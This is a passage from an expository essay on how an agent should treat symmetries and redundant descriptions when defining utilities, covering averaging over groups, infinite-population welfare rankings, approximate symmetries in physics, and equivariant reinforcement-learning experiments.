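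The rotation mixes the agent's beliefs with its values but leaves its preferences unchanged. It therefore extends the freedom to rescale utilities, and we can't use it to learn which differences in the world are real. Researchers who try to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour meet a similar problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, under a common model of behaviour, two reward functions lead to the same policy exactly when they differ only by two kinds of change. One adds a bonus when the agent enters a state and takes it back, adjusted for delay, when the agent leaves. The other redistributes reward among an action's possible results while keeping the average reward the same. These changes don't alter the states, so they can't show that two states are really one.

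Preferences over events make some ontological crises easier to resolve. An agent that values the event "the room is warm" can keep that value when it replaces classical physics with quantum physics. It still has to learn which quantum states make a room warm, but it can treat this as a question of fact. But a theory of preferences over events doesn't determine which events the agent should be able to describe. "The ship gains 4" is an event in Galilean spacetime and "the ship moves at 17 through absolute space" is not, because any history in which the second is true has boosted versions in which it is false. The events that survive a change of model include either all or none of each orbit, so the agent still has to choose a group to decide which events to keep.

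## What goes wrong when the group is too small or too large?

An agent will give things up for differences that don't exist if it ignores too few transformations, and it will be unable to tell some good outcomes from bad ones if it ignores too many.

### Two engineers and a probe

Suppose Carla and Dev control a 1,000-kilogram probe drifting beside a buoy in deep space. Both accept Newton's laws and want the probe to be at absolute rest. Carla believes the buoy is at rest, so she would leave the probe alone. Dev believes the buoy is moving right at 10 metres per second, so he fires the engine to push the probe left. If the exhaust leaves the engine at 3,000 metres per second, this takes about 3.3 kilograms of fuel. Carla then burns about the same amount to undo the change, and they can repeat this until the fuel runs out.

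If boosts are redundant, neither Carla nor Dev can get what they want, because no motion of the probe counts as absolute rest. The engine changes the probe's velocity relative to the buoy, but they care about that only as a means to something else.

More evidence won't bring them to agree. Let u be the buoy's velocity through absolute space. Since a boost can change u without changing anything they could observe, their evidence E is equally probable whatever u is. By Bayes' rule, the odds between any two values of u after seeing the evidence are

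P(u₁|E) / P(u₂|E) = P(E|u₁)P(u₁) / P(E|u₂)P(u₂) = P(u₁) / P(u₂)

which are the odds they started with. Evidence usually brings people with different opinions closer together, but here both can reason perfectly and disagree forever.

Believing in absolute rest does no such harm to someone whose goals don't depend on it. If Carla only wanted the probe to stay near the buoy, she would never waste fuel trying to reach absolute rest.

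### Counting one possibility several times

Redundant descriptions can also distort an agent's calculations when its utility function ignores them. Suppose a corridor has five cells and identical ends, and reflecting it changes only the description. The orbits are {1, 5}, {2, 4} and {3}, so the agent has three possible positions: at an end, next to an end or in the middle.

Suppose the agent's utility is 4 at either end, 6 in the middle and 0 elsewhere. If it values each possibility by adding the utilities of its descriptions, an end gets 4 + 4 = 8 and the middle gets 6. The agent therefore goes to an end, although it would be better off in the middle.

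The same mistake can affect probabilities. Suppose the agent doesn't know where it is, and we offer it a bet in which it gains 6 units of utility if it is in the middle and loses 2 if it isn't. If it gives each of the five cells a probability of 1/5, the bet is worth 6/5 − 8/5 = −0.4, and it should refuse. If it gives each of the three possibilities a probability of 1/3, the bet is worth 2 − 4/3, or about 0.67, and it should accept. The three possibilities might not be equally likely, but the agent needs evidence about the corridor to decide that, and the number of ways to describe a position is not such evidence.

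If the group includes shifts, every orbit is infinite. Adding up utility over descriptions then gives an infinite total to every arrangement with any positive utility, so the agent can't compare them.

### How much a large group loses

Now suppose the group is too large, so that some orbit contains states that really differ in utility. Let m be the lowest true utility in the orbit and M the highest. The agent has to give the entire orbit one number, c. Since

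(M − c) + (c − m) = M − m

at least one of the two brackets is half of M − m or more. Whatever number the agent chooses, it therefore misses some state's true utility by at least half the orbit's range. The midpoint between m and M achieves this minimum.

We can also measure the average error. If μ is the mean utility in the orbit, weighted by the probability of each state, the mean squared error is

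average of (U − c)² = variance of U + (μ − c)²

The last term disappears when c = μ, so the smallest possible mean squared error is the variance within the orbit.

Both results apply to de Blanc's four-cell corridor, where the utilities are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Reflection puts cells 1 and 4 in one orbit, and cells 2 and 3 in another. Grouping cells 2 and 3 causes no error because both have a utility of 0. Cells 1 and 4 have utilities of 0 and 1, so the midpoint, ½, differs from each by ½. If those two cells are equally likely, the variance is ¼. If the agent is equally likely to be in any of the four cells, its overall mean squared error is at least ½ × ¼ + ½ × 0 = ⅛.

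The best number can differ between the two measures. If the agent is three times as likely to be in cell 4 as in cell 1, the mean utility over that orbit is ¾. Using ¾ reduces the mean squared error within the orbit to 3/16, but increases the error in the utility of cell 1 from ½ to ¾.

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) proves the variance bound for machine-learning models that must give every member of an orbit the same output. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) includes a similar bound for models that predict labels instead of numbers. Such a model is wrong at least as often as an item's correct label differs from the most common one in its orbit. For example, if the label is whether a cell of the corridor meets the agent's goal, cells 1 and 4 have different labels, so a model that gives mirror-image cells the same label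 is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

If each of an agent's utilities is off by half the range, it can lose the entire range when it chooses, because it may overvalue the option it takes by half the range and undervalue the one it rejects by just as much. For example, an agent that assigns a utility of ½ to both ends of the corridor will go to the left end for a bribe of 0.01, giving up 1.

This assumes that the two ends really differ. If reflection is a redundancy, there is no separate true utility for each end, and the "error" departs only from an agent's earlier, mistaken opinion.

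### Averaging over the group

An agent that decides to ignore a finite group can repair its utility function by averaging. If the group has N transformations, the new utility is

Ū(x) = (1/N) × the sum of U(gx) over every g in the group

Ū has the same value at every point in an orbit. Replacing x with hx, where h is any transformation in the group, changes the terms of the sum to U(ghx). As g runs through the group, gh equals each transformation exactly once. The sum therefore has the same terms in a different order, so Ū(hx) = Ū(x).

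In the four-cell corridor, averaging over reflection changes the utilities from (0, 0, 0, 1) to (½, 0, 0, ½). The agent now wants to be at an end but doesn't care which. In the five-cell corridor, the middle keeps its utility of 6, since (6 + 6)/2 = 6, and an end keeps its utility of 4. Averaging therefore avoids the double counting that adding causes.

But the new utility function may leave the agent with no preferences. If the agent in the four-cell corridor wants to be as far right as possible, its utilities for the cells, from left to right, are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Averaging changes all of them to 2.5.

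Some infinite groups also allow averaging. To average over rotations in a plane, we can make every angle from 0 to 360 degrees equally likely. We can't do the same for boosts, because their size has no limit. Under a uniform probability distribution, the boosts from 0 to 1 metre per second would have the same probability, p, as those from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and so on. The probabilities of all these intervals must add up to no more than 1, so p can't be greater than zero. But if p is zero, the total probability is zero, when it should be 1.

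We might instead average over a limited range of boosts and then let the range grow. Let s be the separation of two ships and v the first ship's velocity through absolute space, and suppose an agent's utility is

U = s × v/(1 + |v|)

When v is large, this is close to s if the ship moves right and −s if it moves left. The average depends on how we extend the range.

| Boosts included, as L grows without limit | Limit of the average | What the agent wants |
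|---|---|---|
| −L to L | 0 | Nothing in particular |
| −L to 2L | s/3 | The ships far apart |
| −2L to L | −s/3 | The ships close together |

All three limits are invariant under boosts, but they give the agent different goals, and the group provides no reason to choose one over the others. For Carla and Dev, averaging would remove the goal. If U is 1 when the probe moves at less than 1 metre per second and 0 otherwise, the average of U over boosts from −L to L falls towards 0 as L grows.

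### The order of events in a life

Averaging can remove something important even when it works mathematically. In *Well-Being and Time*, the philosopher David Velleman compares two lives with equal amounts of well-being. One begins with a deprived childhood and ends with success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins happily and ends in misery. He thinks most people would say the improving life is better. He doesn't insist that they are right, but he points out that their view is at least reasonable, and that it can't be true if a life's value is the sum of the well-being at each moment.

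Suppose a life has four parts, with well-being of 1, 2, 3 and 4. To give crude credit for improvement, let the life's value be the sum of these numbers plus the last minus the first, which makes 10 + 3 = 13. If we reverse the order of the parts, the value is 10 − 3 = 7. An agent that ignores reversal has to give both lives the same value, which will be wrong by at least 3 for at least one of them. Averaging over reversal gives 10, the plain sum, and so produces the view Velleman rejects, that a life's value is the total well-being of its parts.

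Velleman thinks later events can change the meaning of earlier ones, as when someone learns from a misfortune, so his account is subtler than a bonus for improvement. The philosopher Michael Slote had suggested that goods count for more if they come late in life. Velleman replies that a politician who could have ten years of success in either his thirties or his fifties, and knew nothing else about his life, would probably be indifferent. He would care whether the success rewarded a long struggle or came just before a collapse, and whether his hard years ended because he won an election or because he won the lottery and retired.

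Running all of history backwards leaves the order of events in memory unchanged, unlike reversing the order of good and bad periods. If causation runs in the same direction as memory, the politician's success still results from his struggle, so Velleman's reasons for preferring one life to the other could still apply after a complete reversal.

### An infinite row of people

In ethics, the clearest conflict over a group that is too large involves an infinite population. Suppose one person stands at every integer on a line. Everyone at position 0 or above has a welfare of 1, and everyone else has a welfare of 0. We then shift this pattern of welfare one step to the right.

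| Position | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare before | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Welfare after | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If shifts don't change how good a world is, the two worlds are equally good. But in the shifted world, position 0 has one unit less welfare and no position has more. The Pareto principle implies that a world is worse than another if it is worse for some and better for none. If we apply the principle to positions, the shifted world is worse.

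The conflict disappears if Pareto applies to persons and the persons move with the pattern. The person who was at 0 is now at 1 and still has a welfare of 1, and everyone else is as well off as before. We can accept that this shift, like Leibniz's shift of the universe, makes no difference, because it leaves nobody worse off.

If people stay where they are and only the welfare moves, the person at 0 is worse off. We might still hold that the worlds are equally good because it shouldn't matter who has which level of welfare, a principle economists call anonymity. Its strongest form requires indifference to every permutation of welfare levels among people, including shifts, so the conflict with Pareto returns. *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* (Pivato and Fleurbaey, 2024) describes this tension as the main subject of the impossibility results about infinite populations.

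This can't happen in a finite population. Permuting welfare levels there leaves the total unchanged, so nobody can lose unless someone else gains. On the endless line, each person receives the welfare of their neighbour on the left, and there is no last person on the right to gain the lost unit.

### Which permutations are compatible with Pareto?

In 2007 the economists Tapan Mitra and Kaushik Basu worked out which permutations a ranking can ignore without violating Pareto. *Intergenerational equity and stationarity* (Demichelis, Mitra and Sorger, 2010) states the theorem for generations numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with a welfare between 0 and 1. The theorem applies to transitive rankings, in which if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. The rankings must also count every world as at least as good as itself, but they may leave some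 pairs of worlds unranked.

The theorem depends on a special sense of "cyclic". A permutation is cyclic if repeating it always brings each generation back to its own place after a finite number of steps. The number can differ between generations and need not have an upper limit. Say that a ranking ignores a permutation if it counts every world as exactly as good as the permuted version. Then:

1. If a ranking of this kind satisfies Pareto, the permutations it ignores are all cyclic and form a group.
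2. For any group of cyclic permutations, there is a ranking of this kind that satisfies Pareto and ignores exactly the permutations in that group.

In the ranking in part 2, x is at least as good as y if some permutation in the group turns x into a world where every generation has at least as much welfare as in y.

Part 1 excludes the shift, which takes 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and so on, and never brings anyone back. (The theorem still applies to people at all the integers, because we can number them in the order 0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on.) Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams*, shows why every infinite cycle causes the same trouble. Suppose everyone from some point of the cycle onwards has a welfare of 1 and everyone before it has 0. Moving this pattern one step changes only one person's welfare. If all the cycles are finite, the total within each one stays the same, so nobody can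 gain unless someone else in their cycle loses.

Requiring every permutation to be cyclic is not enough without the group condition. Lauwers and Demichelis and colleagues both describe a pair of harmless permutations that combine into an infinite shift. Start with welfare levels

0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

and exchange generations 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on:

1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

Now leave generation 1 alone and exchange 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 6 and 7, and so on:

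1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

In each step, people only exchanged welfare with a neighbour. If both steps leave the world equally good, transitivity implies that the last world is as good as the first. But generation 1 has gained a unit and nobody has lost anything, so by Pareto the last world is better.

Economists often use a group called the fixed-step permutations, which divides the generations into blocks of equal length and allows any rearrangement within the blocks. With blocks of two, we can exchange generations 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on. No block length allows us to exchange 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, all at once. A ranking can ignore either set of exchanges but not both, and Pareto gives no reason to prefer one set to the other. If we had started counting one generation later, the group would allow the second set and not the first. It is hard to see why an impartial ranking should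 depend on where we start counting.

Demichelis and colleagues examine rankings that avoid this kind of dependence. They require the ranking of two worlds to stay the same when we add the same new first generation to both or remove a first generation they share. They find that, for a large class of groups, such a ranking can ignore only permutations that leave infinitely many generations in place. Choosing a group so large that adding any other permutation would produce an infinite cycle doesn't solve the problem either. Lauwers shows that describing such a group requires mathematical objects that we can prove exist but can't construct.

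### Giving up something else

Adachi, Cato and Kamaga (2010), in *Extended anonymity and Paretian relations on infinite utility streams*, prove that we can keep Pareto and ignore every cyclic permutation if we require only strict preferences to be transitive. We can then say that each of the two sets of exchanges leaves the world equally good, although together they improve it. But "equally good" is then no longer transitive, so it doesn't sort worlds into orbits, and we can't treat the worlds it connects as a single possibility. Ignoring an infinite shift would still violate Pareto.

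Weakening Pareto allows larger groups, but only for some scales of welfare. Weak Pareto guarantees an improvement only when everyone gains. According to *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020), Basu and Mitra proved that ranking worlds by their lowest welfare level satisfies both weak Pareto and anonymity if all welfare levels are natural numbers. Permuting people doesn't change the lowest level, and if everyone gains, each person gains at least one unit, so the lowest level rises.

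This fails when welfare can be any number from 0 to 1. If everyone starts at 0 and the new levels are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, everyone gains, but the levels still come as close to 0 as we like. The same source reports that no numerical measure can satisfy both principles on such a scale. Lauwers gives an example where an infinite shift makes everyone better off. Suppose the levels along the line are

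…, 1/7, 1/5, 1/3, 1, 1½, 1¾, 1⅚, …

If each person receives the level of the neighbour on their right, everyone gains.

Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, show that a numerical measure can satisfy anonymity and a related principle, almost weak Pareto, exactly when the scale contains no set of welfare levels ordered like the integers, without end in both directions. Lauwers's levels have this order. The natural numbers contain no such set because they can't go down forever. Where a measure exists, Dubey and Laguzzi construct one that ignores every permutation, including shifts.

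An agent with a utility function needs a numerical measure of this kind, and the full Pareto principle makes one much harder to find. Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, prove that no real-valued function satisfies both Pareto and equal treatment of generations, even if the function can jump between similar worlds. Equal treatment here means only that exchanging the welfare of two generations makes no difference. The result doesn't apply to the rankings in Mitra and Basu's later theorem, because those rankings don't have to be expressed as numbers.

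Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, keep Pareto and weaken the symmetry requirement instead. They allow a world to be better than its permuted version, but if x is at least as good as y, applying the same permutation to both must preserve that ranking. Similarly, for an agent with U = v, a boost changes the utility of each velocity but not how the velocities rank against each other. Each repeated shift of the pattern on the endless line then makes things worse by one unit, without contradiction.

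The drawback is that some worlds can't be ranked against each other. Goodman and Lederman give a proof that they credit to Amanda Askell. Let w be a world where people at even positions have welfare 1 and those at odd positions have welfare 0, and let v be the reverse. Swapping each even position with the next odd one turns w into v and v into w. So if w were better than v, v would also have to be better than w, and the same argument rules out v being better. Now suppose they are equally good. Lowering the welfare of the person at position 0 from 1 to 0 turns w into a worse world, w⁻, so v is better than w⁻. But another permutation leaves position 0 alone and swaps the odd positions with the remaining even ones. It turns v into w⁻ and w⁻ into v, so w⁻ would also have to be better than v, which is impossible. Therefore neither world is better, and they aren't equally good.

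Goodman and Lederman show that this need not leave too much unranked. We subtract each person's welfare in one world from their welfare in the other and add up the differences. If the total is the same in any order, we can use it to compare the worlds. For the shifted pattern, the only difference is the loss of one unit at 0, so the total is −1. For w and v, the differences are endless 1s and −1s, so the total depends on the order. When only finitely many levels of welfare occur in each world, no ranking that satisfies their axioms can compare more pairs than this rule does. One axiom requires the ranking of two worlds to stay the same when we average each person's welfare in both with their welfare in a third world. Goodman and Lederman acknowledge that this axiom excludes some forms of egalitarianism.

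Their approach suits permutations of welfare among people, because it matters to the person at 0 whether they are the one who loses, but it doesn't suit a redundancy. If positions are only places in empty space, and everything on the line, including the people, moves one step right, the descriptions before and after are of the same world, so neither describes a better world.

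## What if the symmetry is only approximate?

A transformation may preserve the laws, or an agent's utilities, only up to a small error. We then can't define an orbit as a set of states that are nearly the same, because "nearly the same" is not transitive. For example, x can be nearly the same as y, and y nearly the same as z, while x and z are clearly different.

Suppose a transformation g changes the utility of any state by at most e. If we apply it n times, each step adds at most e to the change, so

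|U(gⁿx) − U(x)| ≤ ne

If each application of g can change the utility by up to e = 0.01, a thousand applications can change it by 10. All these states are in one orbit, so quotienting can merge states whose utilities differ by 10. Any single number we give the orbit will then be wrong by at least 5 for one of them. If g is a shift, we can repeat it forever, and the error may have no limit.

Someone could exploit an agent that treats an approximate symmetry as exact. Suppose each metre that a crate moves to the left lowers the agent's utility by 0.01 units, but the agent treats all positions as equivalent because a metre hardly matters. If we offer it 0.001 units of utility for every metre, it will move the crate a kilometre to the left, gaining 1 unit and losing 10.

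We could instead divide the line into fixed stretches of, say, 10 metres and treat all positions within a stretch as the same. This relation is transitive, and no stretch contains utilities that differ by more than 0.1. But positions at 9.99 and 10.01 metres now count as different, while 0.01 and 9.99 count as the same. An agent might put effort into moving the crate two centimetres across a boundary we drew arbitrarily.

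None of this happens if every transformation in the group, including the large ones, changes utility by at most e. A single transformation connects any two states in an orbit, so their utilities differ by at most e, and the midpoint of the orbit's range of utilities is within e/2 of each one. Testing only small transformations doesn't establish this bound. If turning a room by one degree changes its utility by at most e, a half-turn could still change it by as much as 180e.

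### A weak drag

Errors can also build up over time. Suppose a probe and a buoy are drifting side by side through a very thin gas. The gas slows the probe according to

v(t) = v(0)e^(−kt)

where v is the probe's velocity relative to the gas and k is 0.000001 per second. The buoy is so heavy that the gas hardly slows it.

If boosts were an exact symmetry of the probe and the buoy, they would stay together whatever their common initial velocity through the gas. The table shows what happens when that velocity is 10 metres per second.

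| Time | Share of its velocity through the gas that the probe has lost | Probe's velocity relative to the buoy (m/s) | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.36% | 0.036 | 65 m |
| 1 day | 8.3% | 0.83 | 36 km |
| 30 days | 93% | 9.3 | 16,700 km |

An agent that wants the probe to stay within 100 metres of the buoy can safely ignore boosts when it plans for the next hour, but not for the next month.

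The size of the boost matters too. If the pair moved through the gas at 10,000 metres per second, they would be 65 kilometres apart after an hour. We could ignore only boosts of up to 10 metres per second, but these don't form a group, because two of them can add up to 20 metres per second. The limit gives us a range of conditions in which a simplified model works, and we can't turn that range into a set of orbits.

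Knowing the strength of the drag is also not enough. If the gas slowed the buoy at the same rate as the probe, they would stay together whatever their initial velocity. The drag would be just as strong, but it would not affect what this agent cares about.

Physicists sometimes adopt a symmetry they know is approximate. Brading and Castellani, in *Symmetries in Physics* (2003), describe how Werner Heisenberg in 1932 treated the proton and the neutron as two states of a single system. Their masses differ by only about 0.14 per cent, and the forces that hold nuclei together affect them almost identically. But half of a group of free neutrons will decay in about ten minutes, whereas nobody has ever seen a proton decay. Treating the two as interchangeable is therefore a good approximation for calculating nuclear forces, but a very bad one for predicting how many free neutrons will be left after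 an hour.

### Mirror symmetry and the cobalt experiment

The drag makes boost symmetry slightly inaccurate everywhere. A symmetry can also hold very accurately in most processes and fail badly in one, as physicists discovered about mirror symmetry.

Until 1956, most physicists assumed that if the laws of physics allow a process, they also allow its mirror image. Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang questioned this because two particles seemed identical except in how they decayed, and mirror symmetry implied that a single particle could not decay in both ways. They reviewed the evidence for the symmetry and found that it was good for electromagnetism and the forces that hold nuclei together. But no experiment had tested it in the weak interaction, which is responsible for many radioactive decays.

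Chien-Shiung Wu and colleagues at the US National Bureau of Standards ran the test in the winter of 1956–57 with cobalt-60, whose nuclei spin and emit electrons when they decay. Suppose a nucleus turns anticlockwise, as seen from above, and emits an electron downwards. In a mirror on the wall, the nucleus turns clockwise but the electron still goes down. If the laws are mirror-symmetric, nuclei that all turn the same way must emit equal numbers of electrons upwards and downwards.

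The team cooled the cobalt to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, so that heat wouldn't disturb the spins, and used a magnetic field to line up the nuclei. They counted the electrons that went upwards, then reversed the field, which turned the nuclei over, and counted again. The counts clearly differed. The difference faded over several minutes as the cobalt warmed and the spins fell out of line, so it came from the direction of the spins. More electrons left on the side from which the nuclei appeared to turn clockwise.

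This law seems to violate SP2, because nothing in Euclidean geometry distinguishes clockwise from anticlockwise. We could either add that distinction to the geometry or restate the law to require only that cobalt nuclei everywhere favour the same side as one another. A mirror image of the whole universe obeys the restated law, so someone who agrees with Leibniz can still count that universe and ours as one. But the restated law requires nuclei in different galaxies to match even though they have never interacted.

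*Symmetries in Physics* includes a chapter by Pooley on what the failure of mirror symmetry implies about the reality of space, and one by Nick Huggett on what it means for a space made only of relations to be orientable. A space is orientable if no journey through it can turn a left-hand glove into a right-hand one. In a non-orientable space, whether two distant nuclei match could depend on the route we use to compare them, so the restated law might have no definite meaning.

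An agent that ignored reflections in 1955 would have been wrong about the cobalt in Wu's experiment only if it ignored reflections of part of the world. Reflecting the laboratory alone changes whether its nuclei match those elsewhere, but reflecting the whole universe doesn't, so a utility function can ignore that reflection without contradicting Wu's result.

Decades of success with mirror-symmetric laws were poor evidence that the weak interaction was mirror-symmetric too. The physicist Eugene Wigner argued that we could never discover any laws if the connections between events varied from day to day and from place to place. But Brading and Castellani point out that discovering laws requires only that the symmetries hold approximately, in the regions where we look. Finding laws therefore doesn't show that their symmetries are exact.

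### From Galilean to Lorentz symmetry

Boosts in the form x → x + ut also turned out to be approximate. In Einstein's special theory of relativity, if a frame moves at velocity v relative to ours, an event at our position x and time t has the coordinates

x′ = γ(x − vt)

t′ = γ(t − vx/c²)

where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). Together with rotations and shifts, these Lorentz transformations again take ten numbers to specify. According to Brading and Castellani, Wigner saw Einstein's theory as the reversal of a trend. Physicists had previously derived symmetries from the laws of motion, and they now began to derive and test laws by means of symmetries.

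The Earth moves round the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second. At that speed, γ exceeds 1 by about five parts in a billion, so for most purposes we can ignore it. The term vx/c² is more troublesome because it grows with distance. Between two ends of a 100-metre ship, it amounts to about 33 trillionths of a second. Over 4.2 light years, roughly the distance to the nearest star beyond the Sun, it amounts to

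4.2 years × 30/300,000 ≈ 3.7 hours

Suppose an agent wants to maximise the total welfare of everyone alive now. In Galilean spacetime this goal is well defined, because boosts don't change which events are simultaneous. In relativity they do, so the total can depend on the reference frame. Suppose the people on Earth have a total welfare of 100, and those in a colony 4.2 light years away have 50 until an accident reduces it to 20. The accident happens at 2 p.m. according to clocks synchronised in the Earth's frame, so at noon in that frame the total is 150. A spaceship passes the Earth at noon, heading for the colony at 30 kilometres per second. In the ship's frame, noon on Earth is simultaneous with about 3.40 p.m. on the colony's clocks, after the accident, so the total is 120. Relativity provides no reason to call either total the real one.

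How much the agent has to change depends on what else it wants. If it wants to maximise welfare over all of time, it can add up each person's welfare over that person's life, as measured by a clock they carry. This total is the same in every frame. As long as people move no faster than 30 kilometres per second, it differs from the agent's old total by only a few parts in a billion. Discounting later welfare by 1 per cent a year makes the result depend on the frame, but a shift of 3.7 hours changes the weight of the colony's welfare by only about four parts in a million. The problem is serious for an agent that wants total welfare never to fall below 130, because it can get what it wants in one frame and not in another. Suppose another event makes people on Earth better off by 30 at one o'clock. In the Earth's frame, the total rises to 180 and then falls to 150. In the ship's frame, the accident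 comes first, and the total falls to 120 before it recovers.

The agent that valued the velocity a ship gains needs a smaller repair. A ship that accelerates from 3 to 7 metres per second gains 4, but if we boost its whole history by 60 per cent of the speed of light, it gains only 2.56. The agent can use rapidity in place of velocity, which along a single line is

c × artanh(v/c)

A boost along that line adds the same amount to the initial and final rapidity, so it leaves the gain in rapidity unchanged. At ordinary speeds, rapidity almost exactly equals velocity, so the agent's everyday choices hardly change.

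The change of group didn't bring back absolute velocity. Earman notes that the spacetime of special relativity has no privileged inertial frame either. Boosts can still turn any velocity below the speed of light into any other. An agent that had given up absolute velocity in Newton's time would have been right, but it would also have had to give up absolute simultaneity, which it had no reason to doubt.

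### Distances between states

Since near-sameness can't define orbits, we can measure how far apart two states are instead of asking whether they are the same. In 2004 the computer scientists Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup proposed distances of this kind, called bisimulation metrics, for agents that receive a reward at each step. A discount factor d, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

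If each action a has a definite result, the distance D between two states x and y is the largest value, over all actions, of

|r(x, a) − r(y, a)| + d × D(xₐ, yₐ)

Here r is the reward and xₐ is the state to which the action leads. Two states are close if every action brings similar rewards in both and leads to states that are also close. When an action's outcome is uncertain, we pair the possible next states from x with those from y to make their average distance as small as possible, and use that average in the second term.

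If corresponding rewards never differ by more than e, the distance is at most

e + de + d²e + … = e/(1 − d)

The total discounted reward an agent can obtain from x then differs from what it can obtain from y by at most this amount. Discounting keeps the sum finite. As d approaches 1, the limit grows without bound, just as ne does.

Suppose an agent in the four-cell corridor with identical-looking ends receives a reward of 1 for each step at the right end, 0.99 for each step at the left end, and nothing elsewhere. If d is 0.99, staying at the right end is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 and staying at the left end is worth 99. The distance between the two ends is 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, which equals the difference in value. The agent can treat the ends alike when a difference of 1 doesn't matter and distinguish them when it does, so it doesn't have to decide whether they are the same.

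With a distance, we can track accumulated error, which we can't do with the relation "nearly the same". If x is 1 unit from y and y is 1 unit from z, x can be up to 2 units from z.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, prove a similar limit for an agent that imposes a symmetry on its whole model by replacing the true rewards and transition probabilities with their averages over the group. If the transitions were already symmetric and averaging changes each reward by at most e, the best achievable value changes by at most e/(1 − d). An agent that chooses its actions using the averaged model can lose up to twice this amount, because its errors about two options can add up.

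Errors about transitions can be much more costly. Let p be the largest amount of probability that averaging moves from one set of results to another, and V the largest possible value. Then Chang and colleagues replace e in the limit with

e + 2dVp

If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and d is 0.99, V is 100. An error of 0.01 in the rewards alone gives a limit of 1. An error of the same size in the transition probabilities alone gives a limit of 198, only slightly below 200, the most that any two values can differ.

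This limit is a worst case, but a small error in the transitions can be disastrous. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 1 at every step, which is worth 100, but has overlooked a 1 per cent chance at each step of falling into a pit, where the reward is −1 forever. The true expected value is about 0.5.

### Experiments with imperfect symmetries

Chang and colleagues tested what happens when a symmetry built into a learning system is wrong or only approximate. They trained agents to reach a goal on a square grid. The agent's state recorded its own position and the goal's, but not the positions of fixed obstacles. Rotating the agent and the goal by 90 degrees therefore left the obstacles in place, so a clear route could become blocked. The symmetry would have been exact if the obstacles had rotated too. With no obstacles, agents with the symmetry built in learned quickly. As the researchers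 added obstacles, these agents' performance fell much faster than that of agents without it.

They also built an agent that decides where to apply the symmetry. It trains two predictors, only one of which is constrained to follow the symmetry. Where their predictions differ by an unusually large amount, the agent treats the symmetry as broken and learns without it. This agent did best at every number of obstacles, and also when half of the obstacles became passable but carried a penalty, so that those obstacles broke the symmetry of the rewards without affecting movement.

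Results on simulated robots varied with how badly the symmetry failed. Strictly imposing the symmetry gave some of the best final results for a swimming robot, where it was nearly exact. For a robot arm that had to reach a given position and orientation, with collisions and limits on its joints, the strictly symmetric agents became unstable or failed, while the selective agent kept learning. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs extra computation and offers little when something like gravity breaks the symmetry everywhere.

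Building in an approximate symmetry can still be better than building in none when an agent has no experience of the transformed situations. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, Wang (2026) trained systems on a limited range of orientations to predict how three-dimensional arrangements of points move. When the symmetry was exact, a system with rotations built in had errors of the same size in every orientation, while an unconstrained system's errors were 17 times larger in unfamiliar orientations than in familiar ones. Wang then broke the rotational symmetry of the simulated world. The symmetric system's errors in unfamiliar orientations increased, but stayed below the unconstrained system's even when the symmetry was more than half broken.

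The comparison favours the symmetric system because the unconstrained one never saw the other orientations. In familiar orientations the symmetric system had no advantage. Its errors were not small either. In three dimensions they were about 43 per cent of the errors from predicting no change at all. Wang says that symmetry transfers competence between orientations but doesn't create it.

Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, compared a correct symmetry with a wrong one. The task was to classify points by their angle around a centre, in a pattern that repeated n times in a full circle. One network averaged its output over the n rotations that preserve the pattern, and another over n rotations at 0.7 times the correct spacing. Both had the same number of adjustable parameters as an unconstrained network. The network with misaligned rotations did worse than the unconstrained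 one, which suggests that a symmetry helps because it is correct, not just because it makes the network simpler.

This was an exploratory study of an artificial task, and Adly changed the main measure after looking at the data, although he regards the harm from the wrong rotations as his most reliable result. The misaligned rotations also don't form a group. When there are two of them, the angles are 0 and 126 degrees, and turning by 126 degrees twice gives 252, which isn't in the set. The experiment therefore shows that averaging over the wrong transformations does harm, but it doesn't quite test quotienting by a wrong group.

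Even if a symmetry preserves everything an agent values, the agent may need the discarded variable as evidence. An upside-down handwritten 6 looks much like a 9, so a system that ignores orientation will struggle to distinguish them. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for whether a dataset contains such evidence. Half the examples are randomly rotated, and a network is trained to tell which half each example came from. If all orientations were equally common originally, the network can do no better than guess. If there are four possible orientations and every example was originally upright, it can be right 87.5 per cent of the time, since only a quarter of the rotated half still look upright.

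Using this test, they found strongly preferred orientations in several standard collections of molecules, materials and three-dimensional shapes. Methods with the symmetry built in helped on some of these collections but not on others, particularly those where the orientation helped to predict the right answer. An agent that wants to pay the amount written on a cheque doesn't care which way up the cheque is, but if it ignores the orientation it may pay 9 pounds instead of 6.

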